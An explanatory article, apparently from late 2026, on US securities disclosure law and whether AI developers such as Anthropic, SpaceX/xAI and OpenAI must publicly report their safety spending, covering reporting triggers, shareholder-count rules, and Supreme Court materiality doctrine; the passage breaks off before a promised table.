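# Securities disclosure law and what AI developers must tell investors about safety spending

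## What securities law makes companies publish, and which AI developers it reaches

Securities law governs how companies raise money from investors by selling shares, bonds and similar instruments. In the United States it is based on the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress passed after the stock market crash of 1929. The 1934 Act created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that writes the detailed rules and enforces both statutes. The law works mainly by requiring disclosure, so a company may offer the public a very risky investment if it describes the risks honestly and publishes its accounts.

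Until 2026, several developers of the most advanced AI systems were not subject to public reporting rules. Google, Meta and Microsoft had published accounts for years, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised money from selected investors and reported to them privately. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. OpenAI is still private. The listings matter to people who follow AI safety because developers often describe safety as a priority but rarely publish what they spend on it. Listed companies must publish a great deal of financial information, but US securities law does not specifically require them to disclose safety spending.

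### Disclosure when a company sells securities

The 1933 Act applies when securities are sold. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the SEC and may not complete any sale until the statement takes effect. Companies usually file Form S-1 for a first listing, or initial public offering (IPO). The prospectus is the part of the registration statement that goes to investors.

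SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has a typical layout. After a summary, it lists the risk factors, which are warnings about whatever makes the investment speculative or risky. Later chapters cover how the company will use the money, how its business works, what it pays its executives and what dealings it has had with insiders. Management also discusses the financial results, and the audited accounts are at the back.

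SEC staff read the draft and send comments, often asking for more detail, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good buy. The cover of SpaceX's prospectus states that the SEC has neither approved the securities nor vouched for the document, and that "any representation to the contrary is a criminal offense". A company can submit its first drafts confidentially, so the staff may spend months on a document the public has not seen. The company must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

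Many securities are sold in private placements, meaning sales to selected investors. These sales are exempt from registration, and the buyers receive whatever information they can negotiate, though rules against fraud still apply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all funded their growth this way.

### Disclosure afterwards

A prospectus goes out of date within months, and most people who own a listed company's shares bought them from another shareholder, long after the original sale. The 1934 Act therefore requires some companies, called reporting companies, to file regular public reports with the SEC. A company usually becomes a reporting company by listing on an exchange or making a registered sale to the public, but it can also become one by having enough shareholders.

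The annual report, Form 10-K, is the fullest of the periodic reports. It contains audited accounts, a description of the business, risk factors, significant lawsuits and management's explanation of the results. Companies file Form 10-Q, which is shorter and has unaudited accounts, after each of the first three quarters of the financial year. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the three months to 30 September runs to 59 pages, and its balance sheet shows that the company held $51.3 billion in cash on that date, about twice the amount at the end of 2025.

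The same document includes the heading "Mine Safety Disclosures". In 2010, Congress required reporting companies that operate mines to tell investors about safety violations and deaths at those mines. The standard form has included the heading ever since, even for companies that don't operate mines, but it has no equivalent heading for AI.

A company files Form 8-K when a major event occurs between periodic reports, in most cases within four business days. The SEC's list of events includes large acquisitions, a change of auditor and the departure of a chief executive. In 2023 the SEC added material cybersecurity incidents. The list has no item for AI system failures, so a company would report one only if it fell under another item or the company chose to.

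Congress designed these disclosure requirements for investors, who need the information to decide whether to buy, sell or hold, and how to vote. Journalists, competitors and academics also use the filings heavily, since they are free to read in the SEC's online database, but those readers' needs do not determine the contents. Beyond the specific items on each form, the general test is whether a fact is material, meaning substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. A filing may therefore leave out what a researcher needs to judge whether a developer tests its models properly.

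### Safety spending and why outsiders want the figure

Safety spending here means the money, staff time and computing that a developer uses to make AI systems safe or to test whether they are. It includes the salaries of researchers who study why models disobey instructions, the computing time for tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, and fees to outside evaluators. No accounting standard defines the term, and much of the work has more than one purpose, so two developers could do identical work and report different sums. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

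Outsiders want the number so they can test what developers claim about their priorities. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic presents its legal form as consistent with a commitment to AI safety. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those its conduct affects. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) took the same filing to show the company "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". A budget figure, compiled on the same basis each year, would give readers firmer evidence to compare with these statements about the company's attitude.

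A safety spending figure would measure a company's effort but not its results, since a small team with a good idea may achieve more than a large team without one. A company under pressure to report a high figure could also relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. The figure would probably be most useful for tracking one company over time, where the definition can stay fixed, and least useful for ranking companies that each wrote their own definition.

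### Where each developer stands

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026. xAI makes the Grok chatbot and had acquired X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) dates SpaceX's confidential IPO filing to 1 April, and the public version appeared on 20 May. In its June amendment, SpaceX offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, for a total of about $75 billion. The shares began trading on Nasdaq that month.

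Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had submitted its own confidential draft Form S-1. It published the form on 26 October and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, with 980 million shares priced at $83, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders sold roughly 24 million of the shares, according to figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, which leaves about $79 billion for Anthropic before fees. The company's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day.

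OpenAI also submitted a draft S-1 confidentially, but went no further. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), dated 8 June, the company said that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Investors had valued it at $852 billion in March (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion*, 2026). Citing the *Financial Times*, Kitson's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026) reports that by December the company was trying to raise another $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had moved its expected listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

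The older technology companies have been reporting for much longer. Microsoft listed in 1986, Google in 2004 and Meta, then called Facebook, in 2012. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and files no SEC reports of its own. By contrast, the start-up Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has raised its money in private rounds.

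| Developer | Position in December 2026 | Public reports to the SEC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet (Google listed in 2004) | Alphabet's, for the whole group |
| Meta | Listed since 2012 | Its own |
| Microsoft | Listed since 1986 | Its own |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026; SpaceX listed in June 2026, raising about $75 billion | SpaceX's, for the whole group |
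| Anthropic | Listed on 19 November 2026 in an offering of $81.3 billion | Its own, starting now |
| OpenAI | Private; confidential draft S-1; listing expected in the first half of 2027 | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private start-up | None |

### Two gaps

The last two rows of the table show the coverage gap, which is the absence of public reports from developers that are not reporting companies. OpenAI is the important case because of its size. Kitson puts its operating loss at around $13.5 billion in a single quarter and reports that the company forecasts revenue of $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027. He also reports complaints that its annualised figures, which scale up revenue from a short recent period to a full year, are ambiguous. Outsiders have no filed accounts against which to check any of this. Some information is available in other companies' reports. Microsoft,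 which owns a large stake in OpenAI, stated in its results for the quarter to September 2025 that the investment had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. That helps outsiders estimate the scale of OpenAI's losses, but it doesn't show what OpenAI spent the money on.

In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2026), an OpenAI executive said that once a company is listed, "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you". SpaceX's listing, for example, disclosed financial results from earlier years of xAI, which had never published accounts. The same owner had controlled both companies, so SpaceX restated its past accounts as though xAI had already belonged to it. SpaceX has published quarterly results since then. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter and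 overtook that of Starlink, the company's satellite internet service.

The coverage gap has therefore closed for xAI, but its listing did not close the content gap, which is the lack of a safety spending figure in the reports companies do file. In its registration statement, SpaceX reported research and development spending in its AI business of $5,064 million for 2025, up from $1,176 million for 2024, and attributed the increase to faster deployment of computing capacity for developing Grok. Each year's figure is a single total, so a reader cannot work out how much was spent on testing Grok or stopping it from giving dangerous help, and how much on making it more capable.

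Without a breakdown of research spending, investors could miss a large fall in the share going to safety. Research spending in this business rose a little more than fourfold in one year. If a developer growing at that pace had doubled its safety budget over the same period, it could truthfully announce the doubling even though safety's share of its research spending had fallen by more than half. An investor who saw only the total could not tell that company from one whose safety budget had kept pace.

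A company can disclose its safety spending without disclosing its full accounts, or the reverse. OpenAI could publish an audited safety figure and stay private, and it would still not have to publish a balance sheet. Anthropic's first annual report, on the usual timetable for a newly listed company, is due by the end of March 2027 and must contain audited accounts for the whole business. No item on Form 10-K specifically requires safety spending, so unless Anthropic discloses the figure voluntarily, the case for including it will depend on whether it is material.

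## How a very large company can stay outside public reporting

Despite its size, OpenAI does not have to file public annual reports, because the duty to report does not depend on what a company is worth. Under the 1934 Act, a company must file periodic reports only if it lists securities on an exchange (section 12(b)), has enough shareholders of the kind the law counts (section 12(g)), or sells securities to the public under a registration statement (section 15(d)).

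### The three triggers

Brokers may not trade a security on a US exchange until the company has registered it there, and section 12(b) sets out what the application must contain. This registration, under the 1934 Act, covers a whole class of securities, such as the company's ordinary shares, whereas registration under the 1933 Act covers a particular sale. The company must file periodic reports for as long as the class stays registered. SpaceX and Anthropic both took on this duty when they listed.

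Section 15(d) applies once a registration statement for a public sale takes effect, whether or not the securities trade on an exchange, so a family-owned manufacturer that sells registered bonds to the public has to report. The duty to report lapses in any later financial year that begins with fewer than 300 holders of record, meaning owners listed on the company's books.

Section 12(g) covers companies that have neither listed nor sold shares to the public but have acquired many shareholders. Congress added it in 1964, when many shares traded between dealers, outside the exchanges. The section also lets any company register a class of shares voluntarily, according to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. OpenAI could therefore publish audited accounts every year without listing.

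### The test in section 12(g)

A company must register a class of shares if, on the last day of its financial year, its total assets exceed $10 million and the class has either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors. The company then has 120 days to file, usually on Form 10, which requires much the same information as an application to list. The registration takes effect within 60 days of filing.

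The asset condition excludes only small companies. Every leading AI developer has far more than $10 million in assets, and no higher level of assets, revenue or market value triggers the reporting requirement by itself, so for these developers the outcome depends on the number of holders.

The law counts the holders of each class of shares separately, and shares are in the same class only if they are similar in character and give holders similar rights. AI start-ups generally issue preferred shares to investors, who get their money back first if the company fails, and ordinary shares to staff. A company with 1,500 holders of each could stay below the limit for both classes.

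Accredited investors are people and institutions that the SEC presumes can look after themselves. An individual usually qualifies with an income above $200,000 in each of the last two years, or with more than $1 million in wealth apart from a main home. The SEC has proposed also admitting people who pass an exam or hold certain professional credentials (Shaw, 2026, *SEC rule would let investors take exam to qualify as accredited*). Fewer shareholders would then count towards the limit of 500.

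The company has to judge each holder's status at its year-end. When the SEC wrote the detailed rules in 2016, several business groups asked it to let companies rely on what investors had told them when buying the shares. The agency refused, explaining in *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements* that such information might be decades old. The company needs a reasonable belief that each investor still qualifies. If a reasonable belief turns out to be wrong, the count for that year stands.

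### Who counts as a holder

Rule 12g5-1, *Definition of securities "held of record"*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out how to count holders. The count starts from the names in the company's shareholder records. A corporation, partnership or trust counts as one person, as do two people who own shares jointly. A venture capital fund that invests for 200 pension schemes is therefore one holder.

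Most shares in listed US companies are registered in the name of Cede & Co., which holds them for banks and brokers, so counting only the names in the records would give many large companies very few holders. PwC's *How is the number of record holders determined under Rule 12g5-1?* reproduces the answer that each account such a custodian holds shares for counts as a separate holder.

A special purpose vehicle counts as one shareholder of record. It is a company or partnership that pools many investors' money to buy shares in a single business. The vehicle owns the shares, so only its name goes into the records, even if several hundred people paid for the shares.

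To prevent abuse, the rule counts the people behind a vehicle individually if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the form of ownership is "used primarily to circumvent" the reporting requirements. The word "primarily" makes this hard to apply, because a vehicle nearly always has some other purpose. For example, it lets people invest who could not meet the company's minimum alone, and it gives the company one shareholder to deal with instead of hundreds.

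In 2012 Congress asked the SEC whether it needed stronger powers to enforce the safeguard. Holland & Knight's *JOBS Act Section 504 Report on Authority to Enforce Exchange Act Rule* (2012) recounts that the agency's staff concluded it did not. The staff reasoned that companies might have less motive to evade the limit on holders because Congress had just raised it. But the new limit was only six months old, and the staff accepted that its effects would take time to appear. Their conclusion is weak evidence about a market in which private companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

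### Why staff paid in shares do not count

The shareholder count leaves out people who received their shares under an employee compensation plan, provided the company issued the shares without a registered offering. Start-ups often pay staff partly in shares because they are short of cash, and those employees have not responded to a request for investment as outside buyers have. Without the exclusion, a company that hired quickly could have to publish its accounts because it paid its workers partly in shares.

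The exclusion depends on how a person got the shares, so employees who leave and keep their shares remain outside the count. If one private company buys another and swaps its own shares for those of the target's employees, it can usually exclude the new shares too. But an outsider who buys shares from an employee does count if the company records the buyer as the owner. Private companies commonly require their consent to any transfer, which gives them some control over the count.

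The SEC noted in 2016 that the exclusion for employee shareholders applies only when determining whether a company must register. To end a registration under section 12(g), a company generally needs fewer than 300 holders of record, including employees. A developer with thousands of employee shareholders can therefore avoid registering quite easily, but would struggle to end its registration once it had one.

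### A worked example

Suppose a private AI developer has $40 billion in assets and a single class of shares. It has paid 6,000 employees in shares. In addition, 300 investment funds own shares directly, and 40 pooled vehicles hold shares for 5,000 people.

| Shareholders | People or funds with a stake | Holders of record that count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees paid in shares | 6,000 | 0 |
| Investment funds | 300 | 300 |
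| Pooled vehicles | 5,000 | 40 |
| Total | 11,300 | 340 |

The developer has not listed its securities or made a registered sale, so sections 12(b) and 15(d) do not apply. Its assets are far above $10 million, so whether it must register under section 12(g) depends on its number of holders. The 6,000 employees are not counted, as long as they all received their shares under a compensation plan. Each fund and each vehicle counts as one holder, for a total of 340. That is below both the main limit of 2,000 holders and the lower limit of 500 non-accredited holders, so the company owes no periodic reports.

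The result depends heavily on why the vehicles exist. If all 40 existed primarily to avoid reporting, the 5,000 people behind them would count, the total would rise to 5,300 and the company would have to register. With an average of 125 investors in each, counting the people behind just 14 vehicles would bring the total to 2,076, which would also require registration. If the investors were not accredited, four vehicles would be enough, because they would add 500 people to the count of non-accredited investors, which has a lower threshold.

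Private companies do not have to publish their shareholder records, so outsiders cannot repeat this calculation for OpenAI. If OpenAI's financial year ends on 31 December and it exceeded a limit on 31 December 2026, it would have until 30 April 2027 to file.

### How Congress raised the limit

The 1964 law originally applied to companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 holders of record. The holder threshold fell to 500 two years later and stayed there until 2012, while the SEC raised the asset threshold to $10 million by rule.

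Google had given shares and options to so many employees that, largely for this reason, it reached the threshold for public reporting while still private. It filed for its IPO on 29 April 2004, 120 days after the end of its financial year. In a letter to prospective shareholders, its founders said the reporting deadline had sped up their decision to go public. The law required Google only to publish its accounts, not to sell shares to the public, but staying private had much less advantage once competitors could read those accounts.

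Facebook grew larger before the limit affected it. In 2008 SEC staff agreed that Facebook did not have to count a type of share award it was giving employees. Early in 2011 Goldman Sachs invested in Facebook and planned a vehicle through which its wealthy clients could also invest. This drew public attention to the fact that such a vehicle could be counted as one holder. Facebook told investors that it expected to pass 500 holders during the year and to begin publishing accounts by the end of April 2012. It filed for an IPO in February 2012.

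Two months later, Congress changed the test in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act. It raised the limit to 2,000 holders, kept a limit of 500 for holders who are not accredited investors, and excluded staff paid in shares from the count. According to a Widener Law post on the SEC staff's report, about 87% of the companies then reporting because of section 12(g) would not have reached the new limit. The post adds that the staff cited research in favour of a smaller reporting system. The 87% figure covers companies that were already reporting in 2012, so it doesn't measure how many large start-ups have since delayed a listing.

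For a company like the invented developer, excluding employees from the count of holders mattered more than raising the limit from 500 to 2,000. Counting employees, it would have 6,340 holders, well over both limits, but its 340 other holders would fall below even the old one.

### Raising billions without a public sale

A company that wants to stay private also has to avoid section 15(d), so it must raise all its money without a registered sale. Business Law Today explains that the 1933 Act's registration requirement covers a sale to a single person or a family member, and even an offer that the other side turns down. Every private sale therefore needs an exemption.

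The basic exemption is for sales that do not involve a public offering. Because that phrase is vague, the SEC wrote Regulation D to give companies more certainty. Most large rounds use its Rule 506, which does not limit the amount raised. One version of the rule forbids general advertising and permits any number of accredited investors plus up to 35 others. The notes to the 1933 Act on govinfo describe another version, created by the JOBS Act, which allows advertising if all the buyers are accredited and the company takes reasonable steps to check that they are.

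A company can sell securities, most often bonds, to an investment bank in a private placement, and Rule 144A lets the bank resell them to large institutions. A buyer normally needs at least $100 million invested in securities to qualify. The JOBS Act later allowed sellers to offer the securities more widely, provided that only qualifying institutions buy them.

Buyers in a private sale can negotiate to see more, but the public gets very little information. A company that relies on Regulation D must file a notice, Form D, with the SEC within 15 days of the first sale. The form gives the company's name and address, its directors and senior executives, the exemption it is using, the size of the offering, the amount sold so far and the number of investors. It also has a section for the company's revenue range, where the company can tick "Decline to Disclose".

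Form D contains no accounts, risk factors or description of the company's products. The only planned use of the money that the company must disclose on the form is the amount going to its own executives, directors and promoters. A reader could learn that an AI developer had raised $10 billion from 60 investors, but could not tell whether the money was for data centres, salaries or safety research. Some companies file no Form D because they rely directly on the exemption in the statute.

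OpenAI's current round shows how much a company can seek from private investors, and that private money has limits. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut both targets after investors showed less interest than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The reduced target of $20 billion is still larger than almost any IPO in history. A developer that cannot raise enough privately may have to list and accept the reporting that follows, regardless of how many shareholders it has.

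### Confidential drafts

The JOBS Act first allowed confidential drafts for "emerging growth companies", which then meant those with less than $1 billion in annual revenue. Nallengara (2013), testifying to Congress for the SEC, said that the staff received the first confidential draft on the day they explained the procedure.

The SEC opened the process to companies of every size in 2017 and widened it again in March 2025. According to Grant Thornton, it now also covers the Form 10 that a company files when it exceeds section 12(g)'s limit on holders. Such a company cannot use the process to avoid disclosure, because it must still publish the form in time for the waiting period before registration takes effect.

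For an IPO, the company must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before the road show, which is its series of presentations to investors. If it holds no road show, it must publish the statement at least 15 days before the date on which it wants the registration to take effect. It must also publish the earlier drafts, so readers can see what it changed during the SEC's review. KPMG notes that the company has to promise all this in a cover letter with its first draft.

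A company that confidentially submits a draft registration statement does not have to go ahead with the offering. If it abandons the offering, the drafts and its correspondence with the SEC can remain private, as Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements* points out. Submitting a draft does not create a duty to report either, since section 15(d) applies only when a registration statement takes effect.

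OpenAI has been in this position since June 2026. It announced its draft with the words "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" and gave no financial figures (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had said in April that the company already measured its revenue as a listed company would. SEC staff can compare that statement with the accounts in the draft, but the public cannot. Later in June, OpenAI had still not met with potential IPO investors (Dina, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026).

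Other developers moved faster. SpaceX published its registration statement 49 days after submitting its draft. Anthropic, whose first notice contained no accounts (Anthropic, 2026), took 147 days, and its shares began trading 24 days after publication. If OpenAI left a similar gap between publication and trading and listed at the end of June 2027, the public would first see its accounts in early June, about a year after the SEC received them.

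## When safety spending is material to investors

No SEC form has an item for safety spending, so any duty to disclose it must come from more general rules, nearly all of which apply only to material facts. The 1933 and 1934 Acts use the word "material" without defining it, and the working definition comes from two Supreme Court cases about the sale of companies.

### The reasonable investor

The U.S. Supreme Court case *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) arose after National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries and placed five nominees on its board. The board then agreed to sell all of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a proxy statement asking them to vote on the sale. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement omitted several facts, including that National's chief executive chaired TSC's board.

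An appeals court had sided with Northway, defining a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury their shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a "substantial likelihood" that the missing fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. Northway had to show that a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available, but not that the fact would have changed anyone's vote.

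The proxy statement had already disclosed the 34% stake and the five directors, so the chairman's identity added little. The Court declined to call that omission material without a trial, but it said that leaving out the stake and the directors would have been plainly misleading. Most disputes fall between these extremes, and the Court left them to juries, whose decisions are hard for a company's lawyers to predict. A safety spending figure would add more to a filing that gave investors no other way to judge a developer's safety work than to one that already described its staffing, test results and past failures.

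Many people who want to see safety budgets, including some shareholders, are worried about harm to the public, but that concern may not make the information material. Atkins (2026) says in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* that information must at least help investors evaluate financial returns to qualify as material. Atkins chairs the SEC but was giving his own views, and the Court's definition does not explicitly contain that limit. Even so, an argument for disclosure is much more likely to succeed today if it is about money.

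### Why a small amount can be material

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) rejects a fixed rule that errors of less than 5% are immaterial, though accountants have long used that threshold as a rule of thumb. In the bulletin's example, a company's errors overstate its net income by 4%, and its managers and auditor decide that no correction is necessary. The staff accepted a percentage as a first step but expected the company to consider the circumstances too. A small error may be material if it hides a change in a trend, turns a loss into a profit, increases managers' bonuses or affects a part of the business that management has described as important.

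Someone arguing for disclosure of safety spending could point to trends and to management's own emphasis. A developer's safety budget may be small compared with its computing costs, but it may be shrinking while total research spending grows, and the company may have told investors that safety is central to its plans.

However, the bulletin supports this argument only by analogy. It deals with errors in financial statements, and a developer that includes safety spending in a larger research total has made no error, because no accounting standard defines safety spending. The bulletin is also a statement of the staff's views, not a rule.

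### Weighing an uncertain event

In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when facts about an event that may never happen are material. Combustion Engineering began discussing a merger in 1976 with Basic, a small manufacturer that supplied the steel industry. Over the next two years Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating, but in December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued.

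The Court held that the materiality of a possible event depends on the probability that it will happen and its expected magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". For a merger, board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers are evidence of probability. The Court agreed with an earlier judge that a buyout is the most important event in a small company's life, because it ends the company, and that talks about one can therefore be material at an early stage even though most such talks fail. It rejected Basic's argument that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on the price and structure of the deal, and the lower court's view that denying a fact is enough to make it material.

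NYU Law's summary of *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* gives the materiality test as probability multiplied by magnitude. In the opinion, the Supreme Court calls for "balancing" the two and sets no threshold above which an event becomes material.

The Court rejected another fixed threshold in 2011, in a case about a cold remedy that some users blamed for losing their sense of smell. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases* explains that reports of harm can be material even if they are not statistically significant. An AI developer therefore could not dismiss a few serious failures as immaterial just because there were too few for a statistical test.

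### Silence and half-truths

A company may lawfully leave even a material fact out of its reports. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against securities fraud, does not require a company to disclose everything material. It prohibits false statements of material fact and half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what they leave out.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned a company whose terminals stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel that would rule out most use of that oil from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the oil was declining, and its shares fell by about 41%.

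Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie's silence was fraud because SEC rules had required the company to disclose the problem. The Court unanimously disagreed. Under the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue, investors can sue over an omission only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The Court gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake. He tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but not if he says nothing about it.

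A developer that publishes its total research spending without mentioning the part spent on safety is staying silent about its safety spending. Suppose it instead tells investors that it has hired 50 more safety researchers, but not that it has cut their computing power by 80%. The statement about hiring is accurate, but investors would probably conclude that the company was doing more safety work. They could have a claim if they proved that the omitted cut was material, along with intent and the other elements of fraud. Because silence cannot be a half-truth, the rule gives a cautious company a reason to publish less about its safety budget.

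### Omissions from a registration statement

The law is stricter about registration statements, the documents companies use to sell shares to the public. Section 11 of the 1933 Act (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code) covers false statements and half-truths in them. It also covers the omission of a material fact "required to be stated therein", so investors can sue even if the company said nothing on the subject. People who bought the shares can sue the directors and everyone who signed the document, unless they knew about the omission at the time. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

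According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §77k*, damages are normally the price the investor paid, up to the public offering price, minus what the shares were later worth. Suppose a hypothetical company sold shares at $83, the price in Anthropic's offering, and left out a required fact. If the shares were worth $60 when a buyer sued, the buyer could claim up to $23 per share. Someone who had paid $95 on the exchange could also claim only $23 per share. Courts can reduce the amount, but damages for an offering of hundreds of millions of shares could still total billions of dollars.

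Section 11 does not create a general duty to disclose material facts either. No SEC rule mentions safety spending by name, so an investor suing over its absence from a prospectus would have to show that the omission made another statement misleading or that a broader disclosure requirement covered it. Item 303 is the most promising of these requirements.

### Known trends and uncertainties

Item 303 is part of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what filings must contain outside the financial statements. It governs management's discussion of the company's results in registration statements and periodic reports. The company must describe known trends or uncertainties that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on its revenue or income. The SEC's *Subpart 229.300 — Financial Information* directs management to focus on whatever could make past results a poor guide to future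 ones. Companies must also disclose known events that are reasonably likely to materially change the relationship between costs and revenues, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize and Enhance Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2020).

Safety work could come under this rule if, for example, a developer's managers know that testing its next models will cost three times as much and turn a profit into a loss, or if large customers have warned that they will leave after another failure. Item 303 would probably require the company to explain either situation, but the company could often do so without publishing its total safety spending. A safety budget that has been low for years, with no visible effect on sales or costs, is not obviously a trend. Managers who put the chance of a disaster at 1% a year could also justifiably conclude that a disaster is not "reasonably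 likely".

The SEC can enforce Item 303 even where investors cannot sue. *Trend Disclosure Under S-K 303* (Silverman and Bell, 2017) describes a settlement in which UTi Worldwide's former chief executive and former finance chief each paid $40,000, a small sum for a senior executive, over the company's failure to disclose a known trend.

Investors can sue more easily when the omission is in a registration statement. In *Steckman*, the Ninth Circuit held that a breach of Item 303 automatically supports a claim under section 11. That federal appeals court covers California, where Anthropic has its headquarters. The article *Stuck with Steckman* disputes the ruling, arguing that Item 303 cannot substitute for the separate requirements of section 11.

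| Who acts | Half-truth about a material fact | Silence on a material fact that SEC rules require | Silence on a material fact that no rule requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors, under Rule 10b-5(b) | Can sue | Cannot sue | Cannot sue |
| Investors, under section 11 (registration statements only) | Can sue | Can sue | Cannot sue |
| The SEC | Can act | Can act | Cannot act |

A developer that never mentions its safety budget generally has no duty to disclose it unless Item 303 applies, even if the figure is important to investors.

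The SEC is now reviewing Regulation S-K. Several law firms have suggested letting companies omit information that a specific item calls for if it is not material to their own investors, and Atkins has said that this could be helpful. The change would not immediately affect disclosure of safety spending, because no item specifically calls for it. If the SEC later added one, a developer could decide that its own figure was immaterial and omit it. The agency's November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), does not list Item 303 among the parts of Regulation S-K it would amend.

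### Three arguments that safety spending is material

The simplest argument for materiality is that investors care about large costs and the leading developers probably spend a lot on safety, so investors would want to know how much.

It is hard to argue that safety spending is material because of its size, since the accounts already include it in research spending. If SpaceX had spent 5% of its 2025 AI research budget on safety, for example, that would have been about $253 million. But investors already know that the whole budget was $5,064 million, and a dollar spent on testing reduces profit by as much as a dollar spent on training. A breakdown would be material only if investors could learn something from it about the company's prospects that they couldn't learn from the total. The argument from size is also least useful where outsiders are most worried, because a developer that spends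 almost nothing on safety has no large cost to disclose.

Another argument starts from the company's reputation:

- Some customers choose a developer partly because they believe its models are safer.
- Those customers bring in a significant share of its revenue.
- Their belief depends on work that the safety budget pays for, so a large cut would eventually drive some of them away.

If these claims are all true, an investor forecasting sales would want to know about the cut. Anthropic's prospectus, covered later, has statements about customers and safety that bear on the first claim. The last claim is the most doubtful. Customers can see a model's price, performance and public failures, but they rarely see the developer's budget. A developer might keep its customers for years after halving its safety spending, or lose many of them after one bad incident despite doubling it. An investor would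 learn more from contract renewal rates. The argument is stronger against a company that advertises heavy safety investment as a reason to buy its products, but hiding a cut would then probably be a half-truth, which the law already covers.

The remaining argument is about accidents and misuse:

- A serious incident would cost shareholders a great deal, through compensation, lost customers or an order to withdraw a model.
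- Spending less on safety makes such an incident noticeably more likely.
- The increase in probability, weighed against the cost, is large enough to matter to an investor.

Critics can reply that nobody knows how much each dollar of safety spending changes the probability of a disaster. One developer may spend heavily on research that prevents nothing, while another avoids a disaster with a cheap filter. If investors cannot estimate the probability from a safety budget, the budget may not help them value the shares, and test results or reports of near misses would be more useful.

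This objection is serious but not decisive, because investors often rely on imperfect indicators. Airline shareholders would want to know that the company had halved its maintenance budget, even though no formula predicts crashes from maintenance spending. The Supreme Court's refusal to require statistical significance also suggests that evidence of danger can be material before anyone has measured the danger precisely. The accident argument is the most persuasive of the three because it applies even to a developer that spends very little. It is more convincing for a sudden cut than for an ordinary year's figure, because investors would have nothing to compare that figure with.

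### A rare and very costly incident

To illustrate the test for uncertain events, suppose a developer is worth $400 billion and its current safety budget leaves a 1% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $100 billion. Multiplying the probability by the loss gives an expected loss of $1 billion a year, or 0.25% of the company's value.

The company now cuts its safety budget by $500 million a year, which raises the chance of an incident to 2% and doubles the expected loss to $2 billion. Shareholders save $500 million but take on an extra $1 billion in expected losses, so they are $500 million a year worse off. A company defending its silence would argue that this loss is about an eighth of 1% of its value. An investor would answer that an incident would wipe out a quarter of the company's value and that its probability had doubled. Either side could win, because the Court did not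 set a cut-off. The merger cases are an uncertain guide to events this rare, because even early merger talks usually have much more than a 1% chance of success.

The calculation has a deeper problem when the harm exceeds the company's value, because shareholders can lose what their shares are worth but do not normally have to pay the company's remaining debts. The next table keeps the chance at 1%, ignores insurance, and assumes, generously, that the company compensates everyone until it has nothing left.

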